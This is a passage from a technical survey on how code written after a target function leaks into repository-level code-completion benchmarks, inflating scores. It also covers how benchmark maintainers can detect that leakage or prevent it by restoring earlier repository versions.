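This looks very different from the original REPOCOD experiments, in which BM25 raised GPT-4o's score from 11.3% to 27.3%. The model in those experiments started with only the signature and docstring, whereas Ma and colleagues' models already had up to 10,000 tokens of the target's file on each side of the gap. That file supplies many of the conventions and similar functions that a search would otherwise have to find. It may also contain leaks, so the score in the "none" row can't be assumed to be free of leakage.

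Leakage can still distort a comparison between methods, because an agent can use scattered clues better than a keyword search can. Using Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ma and colleagues ran SpecAgent on clean repositories and its rivals on leaky ones, and SpecAgent led the best simple method by 9.1 points. The lead would have been 15.4 points if they had run SpecAgent on the leaky repositories too. HumanEvo's nearly unchanged ranking doesn't rule out this distortion, because its seven models all received context in the same way.

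### Why HumanEvo found a larger effect

HumanEvo's clean condition uses earlier repositories, which lack all later code, including functions that only resemble the target. Ma and colleagues removed references to the target but left everything else at its latest version, so a near-copy such as Django's `register_instance_lookup` would remain. Similar later code is therefore present in both of their runs, and the measured rise excludes any help it gives.

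The target's own file probably adds to the difference. HumanEvo replaced this file with its earlier version, and that change alone accounted for about 5 points in Python. Ma and colleagues cleaned the repository that the agents searched, but they don't say whether they also cleaned the code around the withheld function before giving it to the completion model. If the model received the original code in both runs, their score difference reflects only what leaked through the agents' blocks. The cleaning may also have missed some traces, which would reduce the score difference further.

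Subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the effect of similar code, because the studies also used different tasks, models and context methods. Only HumanEvo restored useful code that developers had since deleted, which raises the clean score. Losing helpers from the same commit lowers it.

An older experiment gives some independent support for the importance of similar code. *RepoScope* combined four kinds of context and removed them one at a time on CoderEval. Removing similar functions caused the largest loss with DeepSeek-V3, 11.38%, though callers and predicted chains of calls contributed more relative to their length. The experiment shows how useful similar functions can be, but not how much of that code leaks, because it did not separate functions older than the target from newer ones.

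### Newer models and separate kinds of leak

Neither HumanEvo nor SpecAgent separates the effect of tests from the effect of callers. No 2026 study appears to have repeated either comparison with newer models, but some recent work measures part of the problem.

In the caller experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding one caller raised GPT-5.2-Codex's pass@1 by 7 to 8 points, even when the prompt included a description. With five attempts per task, the gain on CoderEval was 16.5 points. Later code can therefore help even a model much stronger than those in HumanEvo. But these prompts contained no other code from the project. A caller would probably add less in an ordinary benchmark, where the model can also read the target's file and may already have some of the same information.

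Liu and colleagues also tested whether two retrieval systems, RepoCoder and DraCo, could use a caller. They gave each system the target's signature and either an empty repository or one that contained only the caller's file. Both systems used a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B. With a description in the prompt, the caller's file raised RepoCoder's score on CoderEval from 13.30% to 16.04% and DraCo's from 13.10% to 15.08%. On CallerEval, RepoCoder gained 0.3 points and DraCo lost 0.4. In a full repository, the systems would also have to select the caller from thousands of other pieces of code to include it in the prompt.

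The rise in scores also depends on how often callers are available. Liu and colleagues found no callers for 66 CoderEval tasks, so leakage from callers can't raise the scores on those. Half of the other 164 functions had about two call sites or fewer.

Two more benchmarks from 2026 provide related evidence but don't establish how much leaked context raises scores. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) freezes a repository at one date and tests agents on changes that developers merged afterwards. It compares agents with and without stored knowledge about the repository, but that knowledge all predates the changes, so neither score includes leaked context. *ReCUBE* uses tests that Claude Opus 4.1 wrote after studying how other files use the missing code. These tests favour a model that has seen the same files, so the effect of callers would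 look larger than with developers' own tests.

For tests alone, the nearest figure is still TENET's gain of 7 points on REPOCOD from reading tests that researchers supplied on purpose.

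## When callers and tests exist before the function

Later code makes a score misleading only if the people who use the model would not have that code. The case against leaky benchmarks therefore depends partly on how developers work. In full, it runs:

1. Researchers use the score to predict how well a model will write new functions.
2. When a developer writes a new function, no other code calls or tests it yet.
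3. Callers and tests help a model write the function.
4. The score is therefore higher than the model would achieve in real work.

Experiments that deliberately supply callers and tests mostly confirm that they help models complete the function. It is less certain that callers and tests do not yet exist when the function is written. Ma and colleagues state this without qualification when they define the problem, writing that calling code "would not exist prior to the function's implementation". They offer no evidence for it there, and elsewhere they say only that the callers and tests are "often" absent.

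The claim fits Ma and colleagues' own system, SpecAgent, better than it fits most others. In real use, they plan to refresh SpecAgent's stored context only after substantial changes to the repository. If a developer types a call and asks for the function a minute later, the stored context will probably be older than the call, whereas a retriever that searches at the moment of the request could find the call. Deleting every caller is therefore a reasonable way to test SpecAgent, but it may be too strict for a keyword search.

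### Writing the function last

Developers can have callers or tests before the function in several ordinary situations.

| Situation | What the developer already has | What a finished repository adds |
|---|---|---|
| typing a call, then letting the editor create the missing function | one call | tests, documentation and other callers |
| test-driven development (writing a failing test, then just enough code to pass it) | one or a few tests | the rest of the test suite and most callers |
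| filling in a stub, which has a signature but no working body | the signature and colleagues' calls | tests, and calls that colleagues corrected later |
| adding a class with a method that other code already uses | calls to that method and other classes' versions of it | calls and tests for the new class |
| rewriting an existing function | its callers, its tests and its old body | code added after the rewrite |

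In Ma and colleagues' toy project, for example, a developer could type `save(y)` inside `run` before `save` exists. Many editors flag the unknown name and offer to create the function, taking its name and inputs from the call. The model then writes the body with a real caller on screen but usually no docstring.

Calls to a stub are weaker evidence than calls in a finished project. Nobody has run them successfully, so they show what colleagues expected the function to do, and some of those expectations may be wrong.

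Shared methods such as `fit` are probably common in REPOCOD, given its many scikit-learn tasks. General-purpose code calls `fit` on objects of many classes, so someone adding a new class can already read those calls and dozens of other `fit` methods. Removing them all would make the benchmark task harder than the real one.

When developers rewrite a function, as they apparently did with Django's `register_lookup`, they may have fewer tests than benchmarks imply. REPOCOD and RepoEval use only functions that tests run. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied changes that coding agents submitted to software projects. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python submissions they ran none of the changed lines. Some of those lines were presumably new code rather than rewrites.

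### How often tests come first

The most direct evidence comes from recordings of developers at work. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,443 developers for two and a half years, using plug-ins for four code editors that logged when they read, edited and ran tests and when they read and edited other code. Only 43 developers (1.7%) ever met a strict definition of test-driven development, and only 2.2% of the sessions with test runs contained it. Under a looser definition, 136 developers (5.6%) practised it, but just 16 of them did so in more than a fifth of their recorded activity. The recordings confirmed test-driven development in 47 of the 574 projects where developers said they used it.

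These figures probably understate how often a test exists before the function. Test-driven development involves running the tests at set points, and some developers told Beller and colleagues that they skip a run when they already know the result. Leakage depends only on whether the test existed. The percentages are also low because many people did not test in their editor at all. Among developers who ran tests, 11.8% met the strict definition at least once and 37% met the looser one.

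Commit histories cover more projects but show less clearly the order in which tests and code were written. *Usage of test-driven development in open source projects* (Hanhela, 2015) examined 2,500 GitHub projects and matched test files with the files they test. Most of the tests were added in the same commit as the file they test, and only a "distinct minority" of projects clearly put tests first. An earlier study of three projects, *On How Developers Test Open Source Software Systems* (2007), found that testing happened mainly in phases, though many unit tests were added alongside the code.

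When a test and its source file arrive in the same commit, the history doesn't show which was written first. Borle, Feghhi and colleagues give the same warning about their data in *Analyzing The Effects of Test Driven Development In GitHub*, which cover 256,572 Java repositories. Of these, 41,301 contained tests. In about 15,800 of those, or 38%, every test file that the researchers could match to a source file arrived before it or with it. Many of these projects tested only a small part of their code, and in only 1,991 did the tests also refer to more than 90% of the classes.

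Even those 1,991 may be a poor guide to projects like those in REPOCOD. After Borle and colleagues excluded the smallest, the rest still had a median of only 9 commits and 82 lines of code. Some may have been nearly complete when they reached GitHub, in which case their commit histories cannot show what was written first.

Both commit studies also compare the dates of whole files, but a benchmark would need the order in which each function and its test were written. If a developer adds a function to a five-year-old file, the matching test file may be just as old, but the test for that function could still come a week later.

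Software written by AI raises the same problem. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) examined projects that people built largely by instructing a model. Of the 177 projects with tests, 86 had them in the first commit, and the median project had its first test by the second. Tests therefore arrive early in the project, but possibly still after the functions they check. If a model writes a test from the task description and then writes the function, the test can help it catch mistakes, but unlike a leaked developer's test, it contains no knowledge from the developer.

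None of these studies recorded when developers wrote calls, so they give no estimate for cases where someone writes the caller first, which most directly contradict Ma and colleagues.

### Completing code in the middle of a file

Developers often return to a file and insert code between existing lines. *Codev-Bench* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) analysed usage data from a commercial completion tool and found that in just over 20% of cases, nothing followed the cursor within the function the user was writing. In most of the other cases, some later lines were presumably already there, so a benchmark that always removed them would be unrealistic.

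In the same data, whole functions made up only 5.71% of completions, while ordinary statements made up 68.51%, so a function-body benchmark is a limited predictor of performance on most completions. But those figures describe suggestions that appear as someone types, and coding agents now write whole functions and files at once.

Codev-Bench has separate scenarios for complete and incomplete surrounding code. GPT-4o solved 45.19% of tasks when everything around the gap was intact and 5.32% when the rest of the function or file was missing. The two scenarios use different sets of tasks, so the missing code may not account for the whole drop. Still, a single average would hide the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also chose repositories less than four months old to avoid training contamination, and this limits how much later code can accumulate.

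Having code after the cursor is realistic, but the code that follows a gap in a finished file may not be what a developer would have had when writing the missing line. In their work on CARET, Wang and colleagues found that removing the code after the gap lowered exact matches from 41.75% to 34.94% on RepoEval's line tasks and from 43.52% to 37.26% on its call tasks. Almost all the benefit came from the first 128 tokens after the gap. In a finished file, those are often lines that the developer wrote just after writing the missing one. A developer inserting a line into older code would also have lines below the cursor, but they would not yet depend on the new line.

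Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *RepoMasterEval*, also tried to imitate everyday completion. Their 288 Python and TypeScript tasks remove code from anywhere in a file, including the middle of a function, and supply the code on both sides. BM25 searches every other file in the finished repository. In their sample task, the model must write the last three lines of `get_or_create_composite_action`, and the search returns `get_or_create_workflow`, which ends with the same three lines apart from a variable name. Reusing those lines is what a good completion tool should do if the developer wrote `get_or_create_workflow` first, but the prompt contains a leak if that function came second. Wu and colleagues don't describe checking which function is older.

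RepoMasterEval nevertheless tracked real use fairly well. A company tested successive versions of its own completion model for a month. Between the first version and the last, RepoMasterEval scores rose by 5.1% in Python and 8.1% in TypeScript, and users accepted more of its suggestions in both languages. The model's HumanEval score fell by 14.8%. The result suggests that a benchmark with possible leaks can still help a company choose between versions of a model, even if its scores are too high. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only three updates and users can accept wrong code.

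### More than the developer had

Suppose that developers have an early caller or test for a share $p$ of the functions they write. Let $L$ and $C$ again be a model's leaky and clean scores, and $E$ its score with only the early callers and tests. If both groups of functions are equally difficult, the benchmark overstates real performance by

$$L - [(1-p)C + pE] = (1-p)(L-C) + p(L-E).$$

In HumanEvo's main Python experiment, GPT-4's gap between $L$ and $C$ was 8 points. Beller and colleagues' looser definition covered 5.6% of developers. If the same share of functions had an early test, and that test helped as much as all the later code, the overstatement would be 7.6 points. If half of all functions had early callers or tests that provided half the benefit, the overstatement would be 6 points. These figures are only illustrative, because HumanEvo's gap also includes help from later code that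 merely resembles the target. But the overstatement disappears only if nearly every function has early context and that context is about as useful as the finished repository.

A developer who works test-first may have one failing test when starting a function, whereas an average REPOCOD target has hundreds. Developers add many tests later, when users report bugs or the function gains new options. Those tests cover problems that nobody had thought of when the function was new. The number of tests matters because an agent with three tests did much better on REPOCOD than an agent with one.

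The reply is weaker for callers because, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the first caller provided most of the benefit and the others usually added little. A developer who wrote seaborn's `_get_palette` before `color_palette` would already have had six calls to `color_palette`. Callers added over the following years might not have helped a model much more.

Some projects also start with the full test suite. A team translating a library into another programming language can start with all the original tests, and a team implementing a published standard may have an official test suite. If a benchmark hid the tests, its scores would underestimate how well a model would do on these projects.

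### What a benchmark has to specify

A score is interpretable only if the benchmark's builders say which moment in development each task represents. "Completing a function in a real repository" is too vague, since it covers all the situations above. They need to specify:

- whether the function is new, a stub or a rewrite, and whether the model can read an old body
- which callers and tests the model can see, and why a developer would already have them
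- whether the code below the gap dates from that moment or from the finished file
- whether any visible tests also count towards the score
- whether the tool gathers its context before the developer starts the function or when the developer asks for it

A benchmark for test-driven development, for example, could give the model the signature and the developer's first two tests, restore the rest of the repository to the day those tests were written, and score the answer with unseen tests. A pass@1 of 30% would then estimate how often the model succeeds for a developer who has written only two tests for the function. On an ordinary REPOCOD snapshot, the same score estimates how often it succeeds for someone who has lost one function from a mature project but kept everything built around it.

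## How to detect leakage in a benchmark

Maintainers can check an existing benchmark for leakage without rebuilding it. Code written after the withheld function inflates a score only if it is in the repository snapshot, reaches the model and helps the model complete the function. The procedure below therefore checks the snapshot, then checks the retrieved code, then tests the model. Each check misses some kinds of later code, so maintainers need several.

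### Search for references to the target

The quickest check is a text search for the target's name in every file of the snapshot, including documentation and configuration. Nearly every result is relevant if the name is distinctive, like `register_lookup`, but if the target is a scikit-learn method called `fit`, most results concern other classes and someone has to sort them.

A text search for the function's name misses references that use a different word. In the toy project from Ma and colleagues, searching for "save" finds the import line, the call `save(y)` and `print("saved")`, but not the comment about "saving to disk". If the calling file imported the function under another name, such as `store`, the search would find the import but none of the calls.

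A parser can follow `store` back to `save` because it separates code into imports, calls and definitions. It can also rule out many of the unrelated `fit` methods. But it misses comments and printed messages, and it can't resolve names that a program builds at runtime. A person or a language model has to read the code around each call site to find leftover comments and messages. Ma and colleagues used a model this way to score the repositories they had cleaned.

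Neither searching nor parsing finds later code that resembles the target without mentioning it, such as `register_instance_lookup`.

### Break the target and run the tests

Some tests depend on the target without naming it. To find them, the maintainer can replace the target with an assertion that always fails and see which tests break, as Liang and colleagues did for REPOCOD.

Liang and colleagues use the resulting list of tests to grade answers, but these are also the tests that can leak. A maintainer can compare the list with the retrieved chunks and count the tasks in which a scoring test appeared in the prompt.

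The failures can also reveal callers. When an assertion fails in Python, the error message normally lists the chain of functions that led to it, from the test down to the target. These chains identify callers that a parser can't resolve.

This method has several blind spots:

- It can't find callers that no test runs, such as example scripts.
- If a caller catches all errors, the test may still pass. Having the target write to a log instead of failing avoids this.
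- Some tests fail at random, so the maintainer should run the unmodified repository several times first.
- If the project calls the target while loading a file, every test that needs that file will fail, including tests that have nothing to do with the target.

A test's failure also indicates little about how much the test reveals. A test that reaches the withheld function through five other functions may fail and still be useless to a model.

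Zheng and colleagues used a related method to choose functions for HumanEvo. They added only the new tests from each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) and ran the project's tests. Then they added the rest of the changes and ran the tests again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second depends on the new code. This works well for choosing scoring tests, but it can't find tests that developers added later. A pull request can also add several functions, so Zheng and colleagues checked by hand that the tests covered the one they had chosen.

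### Date the retrieved code

The next step is to find out how much of the code in the prompts is newer than the target. The maintainer saves the chunks that the retriever selected for each task and uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed each line in them. If that commit came after the one that added the target, the line is later code.

The share of retrieved lines that are newer than the target and the share of tasks with at least one such line are both worth reporting, because they can differ greatly. If every prompt contains ten chunks of equal length and one of them is new, only 10% of the retrieved lines are newer than the target, but 100% of the tasks are affected. Counting by line rather than by chunk matters because a 50-line chunk may be almost entirely old and still contain a new call to the target. Lines from the target's own commit need a separate category, since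 Git doesn't record which of a commit's lines were written first.

`git blame` dates each line by its last change, however trivial, so reformatting a function or moving it to another file can make it look newer than it is. If a project ran an automatic formatter over all its files in 2022, a function written in 2015 can appear to date from 2022. The maintainer would then count legitimate context as leakage.

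Git has options to ignore changes in spacing, trace moved lines and skip known formatting commits. A more reliable approach is to retrieve the repository as it was just before the target, apply the same formatter to both versions and search the older version for the chunk's text. If the text was already there, the developer could have read it. Approximate matching is still needed to find text with small edits, such as a renamed variable.

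The opposite error occurs when the maintainer dates a target such as `register_lookup` by its last change instead of its first appearance. Calls added in the years between those dates then look like legitimate context.

A date check is enough for benchmarks that freeze the repository before any of their tasks. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent predicts which files a pull request will change. A script checks that developers merged every pull request after the cutoff date, and it found no violations in 200 tasks for each of two projects. The same script would flag every task in REPOCOD, whose snapshots are all newer than their targets. Those flags would be correct, but they wouldn't show which tasks have later code in their prompts.

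### Withhold the suspect code

Finding later code in a prompt doesn't show that it helped. To test that, the maintainer can run the same model on three versions of each prompt:

- the original
- the original without the suspect chunks, meaning those that are newer than the target or refer to it
- the original without an equal number of other chunks, chosen at random

Removing random chunks serves as a control, because changing the amount of code in a prompt can alone affect the score, as unrelated code did in the CallerGen experiments. The random chunks should have about the same length and search rank as the suspect ones, since a retriever's top results are often its most useful. If the model does worse without the suspect chunks than without the random ones, the suspect code was helping.

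Removing all the suspect chunks together is best because one caller often provides most of the benefit. Removing only one of three callers might change nothing, even if the model relies on them. If an agent searches the repository itself, the maintainer has to block the suspect code in the copy the agent searches.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the wording of the prompt. In *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation*, agents' predictions of which files would change became steadily more accurate as the prompts gave more guidance, so the effect of even a small difference in instructions could be mistaken for leakage.

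Running some unchanged prompts twice shows how often results change by chance. This is worthwhile even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, at least one borderline result still changed between repeated runs.

### Compare the results task by task

The comparison should be made for each task, because gains and losses partly cancel in the totals. In HumanEvo, CodeLlama-7B solved 58 of the 200 Python tasks with the latest version of the repository and 44 with the earlier version, a net gain of 14 tasks, or 7 percentage points. It solved 37 tasks with both versions, 21 only with the latest version and 7 only with the earlier one.

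If the later code made no difference, each of the 28 tasks whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{28}{k}\Big/2^{28} \approx 0.013.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It ignores the 172 tasks that had the same result in both runs, since they provide no evidence about which repository helped more. Treating the two runs as independent samples of 200 tasks each would give a $p$ of about 0.11, making the same gain look much more like chance.

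The table shows the test results for all seven models. "Later" counts the tasks that a model solved only with the latest repository, and "earlier" counts those it solved only with the older one.

| Model | Python, later | Python, earlier | Python, $p$ | Java, later | Java, earlier | Java, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21 | 7 | 0.013 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 19 | 4 | 0.003 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
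| CodeLlama-34B | 17 | 2 | 0.0007 | 15 | 6 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 18 | 4 | 0.004 | 15 | 7 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 16 | 4 | 0.012 | 13 | 5 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 | 2 | 0.001 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 0 | 0.00006 | 16 | 4 | 0.012 |

Leakage can't explain the 7 tasks that CodeLlama-7B solved only with the earlier repository. They reflect some mix of code that was later deleted, distraction by newer code, and chance. Chance plays a part because Zheng and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0.8.

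If all 7 were due to chance, a similar number of the 21 probably were too, and leakage accounts for about 14. If all 7 were due to deleted code, leakage could have helped with all 21 tasks, and the net figure understates its effect. The withholding test removes some of this uncertainty because it uses the same snapshot throughout, so deleted code is missing from every run.

The 7 tasks also weaken the evidence that there is any effect. A 14-to-0 split would give the same net gain, but with a $p$ of about 0.0001. GPT-4's net gain in Python is only one task larger than CodeLlama-7B's, but the evidence for it is far stronger because no task changed in the other direction.

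In Java, every model did better with the later code, but only GPT-4 has a $p$ below 0.05. The weaker models solved so few Java tasks that few results could change. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six tasks must change for $p$ to fall below 0.05, so a small benchmark can easily miss leakage. The seven rows also don't count as seven separate confirmations, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

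The counts imply that GPT-4 solved 68 Python tasks (34.0%) with the latest repository, but the main results give 34.5%. The difference is one task, which wouldn't change the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues also averaged three runs without explaining how they converted them to whole-number counts. If they counted a task as solved when most runs succeeded, the counts would vary less by chance than counts from a single run.

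### Read everything the model receives

A prompt can contain clues outside the code itself. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, from May 2026, found such clues in its own experiment, which tests whether outdated code misleads a model. The experiment uses 17 functions whose inputs had recently changed, taken from five Python projects. For example, `_nullpager`, in the click library, used to take three inputs and now takes two.

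In each task, the model writes a short piece of code that calls the function. The prompt contains the current definition, the outdated one, both in either order, or neither, and it is not supposed to indicate which is current. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made an outdated call in 15 of the 17 tasks when given only the outdated definition, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 13. Neither model made an outdated call when given only the current definition.

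Before the final run, the researchers inspected every part of the prompt, including headings and labels. They found that the label on each piece of code differed by experimental condition and could suggest whether the code was current. They replaced these labels with neutral ones, such as `ctx-sig-001-a` and `ctx-sig-001-b`, and ran everything again. The current definition was labeled "a" in 9 tasks and "b" in 8, so the letter was not a useful clue either.

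The main result barely changed with neutral labels, and the two models still made 28 outdated calls in total. In the first run, GPT-4.1-mini had made fewer outdated calls when the outdated definition came first, but this difference disappeared with the neutral labels. The difference was only three tasks, so it could have been chance. The sample is also too small to measure the main effect precisely. For Qwen's 15 out of 17, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 97%.

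A benchmark maintainer can look for leakage by printing complete prompts and reading them. File paths, version notes and labels such as "caller" can provide hints. A script can search for suspicious words, but only those that someone has thought to list.

Benchmarks for agents need a broader audit because agents can look beyond the prompt. If a benchmark deletes a function but leaves the project's Git history in place, an agent can retrieve the original body. With internet access, it can find the finished project online. In *SWE-Time*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) guard against both. They remove the Git history from tasks that ask which automated checks a proposed change would trigger. For tasks that ask which commit introduced a fault, they show the agent the history only up to a cutoff. They also restrict network access, scan the tasks automatically for later evidence and have people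 review all 1,661 tasks for indirect clues.

Another check tested simple shortcuts, such as always choosing the latest visible commit. This would work if the visible history always ended just after the faulty commit. On a sample of 300 tasks, it was right only 0.7% of the time, so the cutoff doesn't reveal the answer.

### Why duplicate checks miss leakage

Many benchmark builders already check for duplicates between their tasks and a model's training data. For *MHRC-Bench*, which covers code for designing computer hardware, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed exact copies of repositories and kept the training and test repositories separate. These steps reduce the risk that a model has trained on the answers.

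Searching for duplicates and splitting data by repository don't address leakage from later code in the task's own repository. A duplicate search won't flag a caller or a test, because neither is usually a copy of the target. A repository split keeps the target and its callers together on the test side. In MHRC-Bench, GPT-5's exact-match rate in Verilog and SystemVerilog rose from 21.9% to 34.4% when the prompt included the code after the gap as well as the code before it. A duplicate search can't show whether developers wrote the code after the gap before or after they wrote the missing lines.

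Training contamination can hide leakage. A model that has memorised a function may solve the task with or without the later code, in which case the withholding test shows no difference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that HumanEvo's code predates 2023 and may be in the models' training data. The withholding test is therefore more reliable on functions written after the model's training cutoff.

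## Preventing leakage by restoring an earlier version

Git keeps earlier versions of a project, so a benchmark builder can give the model the repository as it stood just before developers added the target function. This method, called rollback, removes later code by date, so nobody has to search for references to the target or decide which code resembles it too closely. Zheng and colleagues built HumanEvo this way.

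### From pull request to task

Zheng and colleagues started with more than 10,000 merged pull requests and kept those that added both functions and tests. For each task, they restored the repository to the commit just before the pull request and used only that version as context. They applied the pull request's new tests only to score the model's answer. They accepted a set of tests only if it failed before the change and passed after it. The resulting benchmark has 200 Python and 200 Java tasks.

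Restoring the repository to its state just before the target function was written removes later callers and tests, along with later code that only resembles the function, such as Django's `register_instance_lookup`. It also brings back code that has since been deleted, such as Django's old `Migration` class, and keeps any callers written before the function. If the restored version is too recent, however, it will still contain leaks. For example, the 2019 version of Django would apparently still contain several years of calls to `register_lookup`.

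The scoring tests also date from the pull request. This matters because a project's latest tests may check options that developers added years later, which nobody could have implemented from the original description.

A test that fails before the change doesn't always test the target. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) runs tests on three versions of a project: the commit before the pull request, the same commit with only the test changes, and the full pull request. Sometimes the second version won't build because the tests use names that don't exist yet. The framework counts that failure as confirmation that the feature was missing, and scores solutions with the new tests that pass in the full version. But when a build fails, every test fails, including new tests of other code. It is therefore worth checking manually that the tests cover the chosen function, as Zheng and colleagues did.

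### Functions without a usable past

Some functions have no earlier version of the project to restore. If a project's first public commit already contained most of its code, the history doesn't show what existed before each function. Other functions were added in pull requests that included no tests, so HumanEvo's method can't score completions of them.

Even when there is an earlier version, it may contain very little. In one of the six benchmarks in *Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva et al., 2024), a model completes single lines in newly added Python files, with the project at the commit before the file appeared as context. For the 144 files with the smallest projects, 1,426 of the chosen lines use code from other files created in the same commit, and only 95 use code that was already in the project and nothing from those new files. For the 296 files with the largest projects, 1,019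 lines are of the first kind and 2,901 of the second. Rolling back a young project can therefore turn a test of how well a model uses a repository into a test of writing code almost from scratch.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object in *FeatureBench* that a benchmark built from single pull requests misses features developed over several. A feature often takes more than one pull request, and these are hard to link afterwards. They instead start from a finished project, trace which functions a feature's tests run, and remove those that a sample of other tests doesn't need. This produced 200 tasks from 24 projects, including features developed over many commits. However, the rest of the project stays at its later version. The tracing follows calls from the tests down into the code, so it could miss a caller elsewhere in the project that no selected test runs.

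### A working environment for every version

Running a function from 2015 usually requires libraries from around 2015. Benchmark builders package each version of the code with its libraries in a container, an isolated environment that can run on other machines. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software fixes, has a separate container image for each task.

For *Doc2Feat-Bench*, a benchmark of 634 feature additions, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) reduced this work by making one image per project and a separate set of libraries for each minor version. Some versions still failed, often because the project had not specified exact library versions and a newer library had changed or dropped something the old code used. Jiang and colleagues repaired these failures by hand, but one repair usually fixed many tasks.

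Builders who don't make such repairs lose many projects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started *FEA-Bench* with about 600 popular Python projects. They tried a standard installation on the first 20 pull requests in each project that changed tests, and kept the project if the tests passed for at least one. This left 101 projects, or roughly one in six, not counting 18 packages already covered by SWE-bench. Many of the others would presumably have worked with a customised installation.

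An environment that works today can also stop working. In a separate benchmark on repairing failed automated builds, Bogomolov and colleagues had 144 tasks that behaved as expected, but only 77 still did six months later. The causes included unspecified library versions, missing remote files and connection problems. Those tasks install software as they run on GitHub's servers, so a container with everything already installed should last longer. Containers don't prevent every problem, though. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI leaves out 16 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Some need network access, while others specify libraries that don't work with the task's version of the project.

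HumanEvo had this problem too. Ma and colleagues wanted to test SpecAgent on it but could not set up its container environment, so they built their own benchmark by deleting code from REPOCOD's repositories. They don't explain what went wrong, so the old versions may not be the cause, but a benchmark does little to correct inflated scores if other researchers can't run it.

Ma and colleagues also describe HumanEvo as the only public benchmark they know of that explicitly addresses future context leakage. That overlooks Long Code Arena, which restored old versions in 2024 because later files can use the code being completed and give the model hints. Its completion task compares each predicted line with the original and never runs the project, so it avoids the environment problem and could cover 934 files and 32,803 lines. Comparing text would not work well for whole functions, though.

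Zhou and colleagues' approach also takes much less work to set up than full rollback. They write one set of installation commands per project, which takes about three minutes, and use it for all of that project's tasks.

### Helpers from the same pull request

A pull request often adds several functions that depend on each other. Suppose one adds `export_report` and a helper it calls, `format_row`. Restoring the previous commit removes both, so a model that has to write only `export_report` gets a context without the helper. The model can still pass by formatting the rows itself, since the tests check behaviour, but it has to write more code than the developer's function contains. It may also have to guess details that appear only in the helper.

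If the developer wrote `format_row` first, losing it makes the clean score too low and exaggerates the effect of leakage.

This could affect many tasks. The pull requests in FEA-Bench add 4.49 functions on average, and those in its easier subset add 2.02. Li and colleagues chose pull requests that introduce features, so the average for other changes should be lower. The average in SWE-bench, which consists mostly of bug fixes, is 0.73. These averages don't measure how often one new function calls another.

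Long Code Arena allows a rough check because Bogomolov and colleagues separately scored lines that use code from the same commit. The table shows the percentage of lines that CodeLlama-7B completed exactly, given the code above the line and files from nearby folders.

| Project size | Line uses other new files from the same commit | Line uses code already in the project |
|---|---|---|
| small | 34 | 27 |
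| medium | 42 | 49 |
| large | 55 | 44 |
| huge | 54 | 43 |

The missing definitions did not make these lines consistently harder. In three of the four groups, the model did better on lines whose helpers it could not look up. The two columns contain different lines, so the lines in the first column may have been easier. The model could also see the new file up to the line it had to complete, including any imports and earlier calls to the same helper. Those clues would often be missing if the model were writing a whole function in a file restored to its earlier version, so missing definitions probably do more harm there.

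The visible part of the file can also contain a small leak. A developer may have added an import at the top while writing the line that the model has to complete. Rollback by commit can't remove this leak, because the same commit added both the import and the line.

Li and colleagues make every new function part of the task, so they don't have to decide whether to restore the helpers. The model receives the signatures of all the new functions and classes, writes their bodies and makes any other necessary changes. The real solutions edit 128.5 lines on average, about 41 of them outside the new functions and classes. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-R1, solved only about 10% of the tasks. This design treats helpers fairly, but the score no longer measures how well a model completes one function.

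### Benchmarks that add whole features

Li and colleagues, who built FEA-Bench, cite future context leakage as a weakness of benchmarks that delete a line or a function body. Like HumanEvo, FEA-Bench restores the code from before each pull request and holds back the new tests until scoring. It has 1,401 tasks from 83 projects.

Some information from the later change still reaches the model. In one setting, it receives the old versions of exactly those files that the developers went on to edit, so the selection itself reveals which files the change touched. Providing these files gave no consistent advantage over choosing files with a BM25 search. Given detailed descriptions of the new functions, GPT-4 solved 4.71% of the tasks with the edited files and 3.14% with BM25, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 9.92% and 10.49%.

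Jiang and colleagues use later documentation as the task description. They began with 3,263 pull requests listed as features in projects' release notes, and kept only those that changed the code, tests and documentation. An agent receives the old code and the documentation changes, and has to build the feature they describe. These changes come from the same pull request as the solution, but they serve as a specification, much as a docstring does in function completion.

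Old code and new tests don't always fit together. In 276 of the 634 tasks, the tests initially fail with errors that typically mean a module, function or attribute doesn't exist yet. If the documentation never mentions the required name, an agent could build the feature correctly, choose another name and fail. Jiang and colleagues therefore compile a list of missing names for each task:

$$\text{hints} = \big[(F' - F) \cap (T' - T)\big] - D$$

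$F$ and $F'$ are the names in the affected program files before and after the change, $T$ and $T'$ are the corresponding names in the test files, and $D$ contains the names in the documentation changes. The hints are the new names that both the solution and the tests use but that are missing from the documentation changes. Jiang and colleagues make the hints optional because they reveal part of the solution. In function completion, the signature already gives the target's name, but the same problem arises if a test calls a new helper directly.

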